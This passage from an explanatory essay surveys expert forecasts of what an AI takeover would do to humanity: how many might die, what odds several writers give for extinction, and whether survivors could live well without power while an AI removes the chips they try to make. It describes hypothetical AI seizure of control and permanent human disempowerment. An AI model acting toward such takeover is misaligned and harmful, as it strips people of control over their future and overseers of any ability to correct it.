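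He expects extremes mainly because societies protect people well until their defences fail, and then deaths rise sharply. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they run out of beds, and an army can protect civilians from a massacre until it loses. He also compares takeovers to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a few kill an intermediate share.

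The analogy with hospitals and armies supports the claim that deaths would rise suddenly, but not that everyone would die. Epidemics have killed huge numbers of people in places without working hospitals and still left survivors. People are also scattered across the planet, unlike passengers in a crash, who all hit the ground together. An AI could eventually reach them all, but losing their defences wouldn't kill them unless the AI then attacked them or destroyed what they lived on.

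Christiano, whose estimate is closer to Greenblatt's, thinks a takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, and even then billions could survive. These forecasts differ mostly because of judgements about what an AI would want, so averaging them wouldn't make the result much more reliable.

### Alive without control

Survivors could live for a very long time without regaining power. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that this is the most likely future if companies soon build AIs that can develop technology without human help. People would live well on a tiny share of the universe, and AIs would decide what happens to the rest. Its author suggested a 20 per cent chance of extinction and only a 2 per cent chance that humanity would get a significant part of the universe, leaving more than three quarters for outcomes in between.

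The essay argues that those lives would probably be good. People make farm animals suffer because it makes meat and eggs cheaper. A very advanced AI would have no such use for people, so it would keep them only if it wanted them to exist. It could then look after them very well using almost none of its resources. A critic replied that this works only if the AI's concern for people falls within a narrow range, because an AI that valued them slightly less would let them die and one that valued them more would share power with them.

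A good life for survivors also depends on the AI being very advanced. An AI that didn't yet have enough robots could use people's labour, so it would have a reason to work them hard.

An AI that spared people would probably stop them from becoming dangerous again. Survivors might have plenty of food and better medicine than anyone has today, while machines removed every computer chip they tried to make. They could rebuild their population and their farms, but not an independent industry. If the AI later changed its mind about keeping them alive, they would have no way to resist.

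Greenblatt doesn't consider this a good outcome. He thinks that most of what people lose in a takeover is control over the long-term future, which they lose whether or not they survive. Soares agrees that the best people could hope for after a superintelligence takes over is something like life as zoo animals. Another writer asks what the wolves of 20,000 years ago would have thought of a future in which many of their descendants were dogs. There are far more dogs now than there ever were wolves. Most pet dogs are well fed, but their owners decide where they live and whether they breed.
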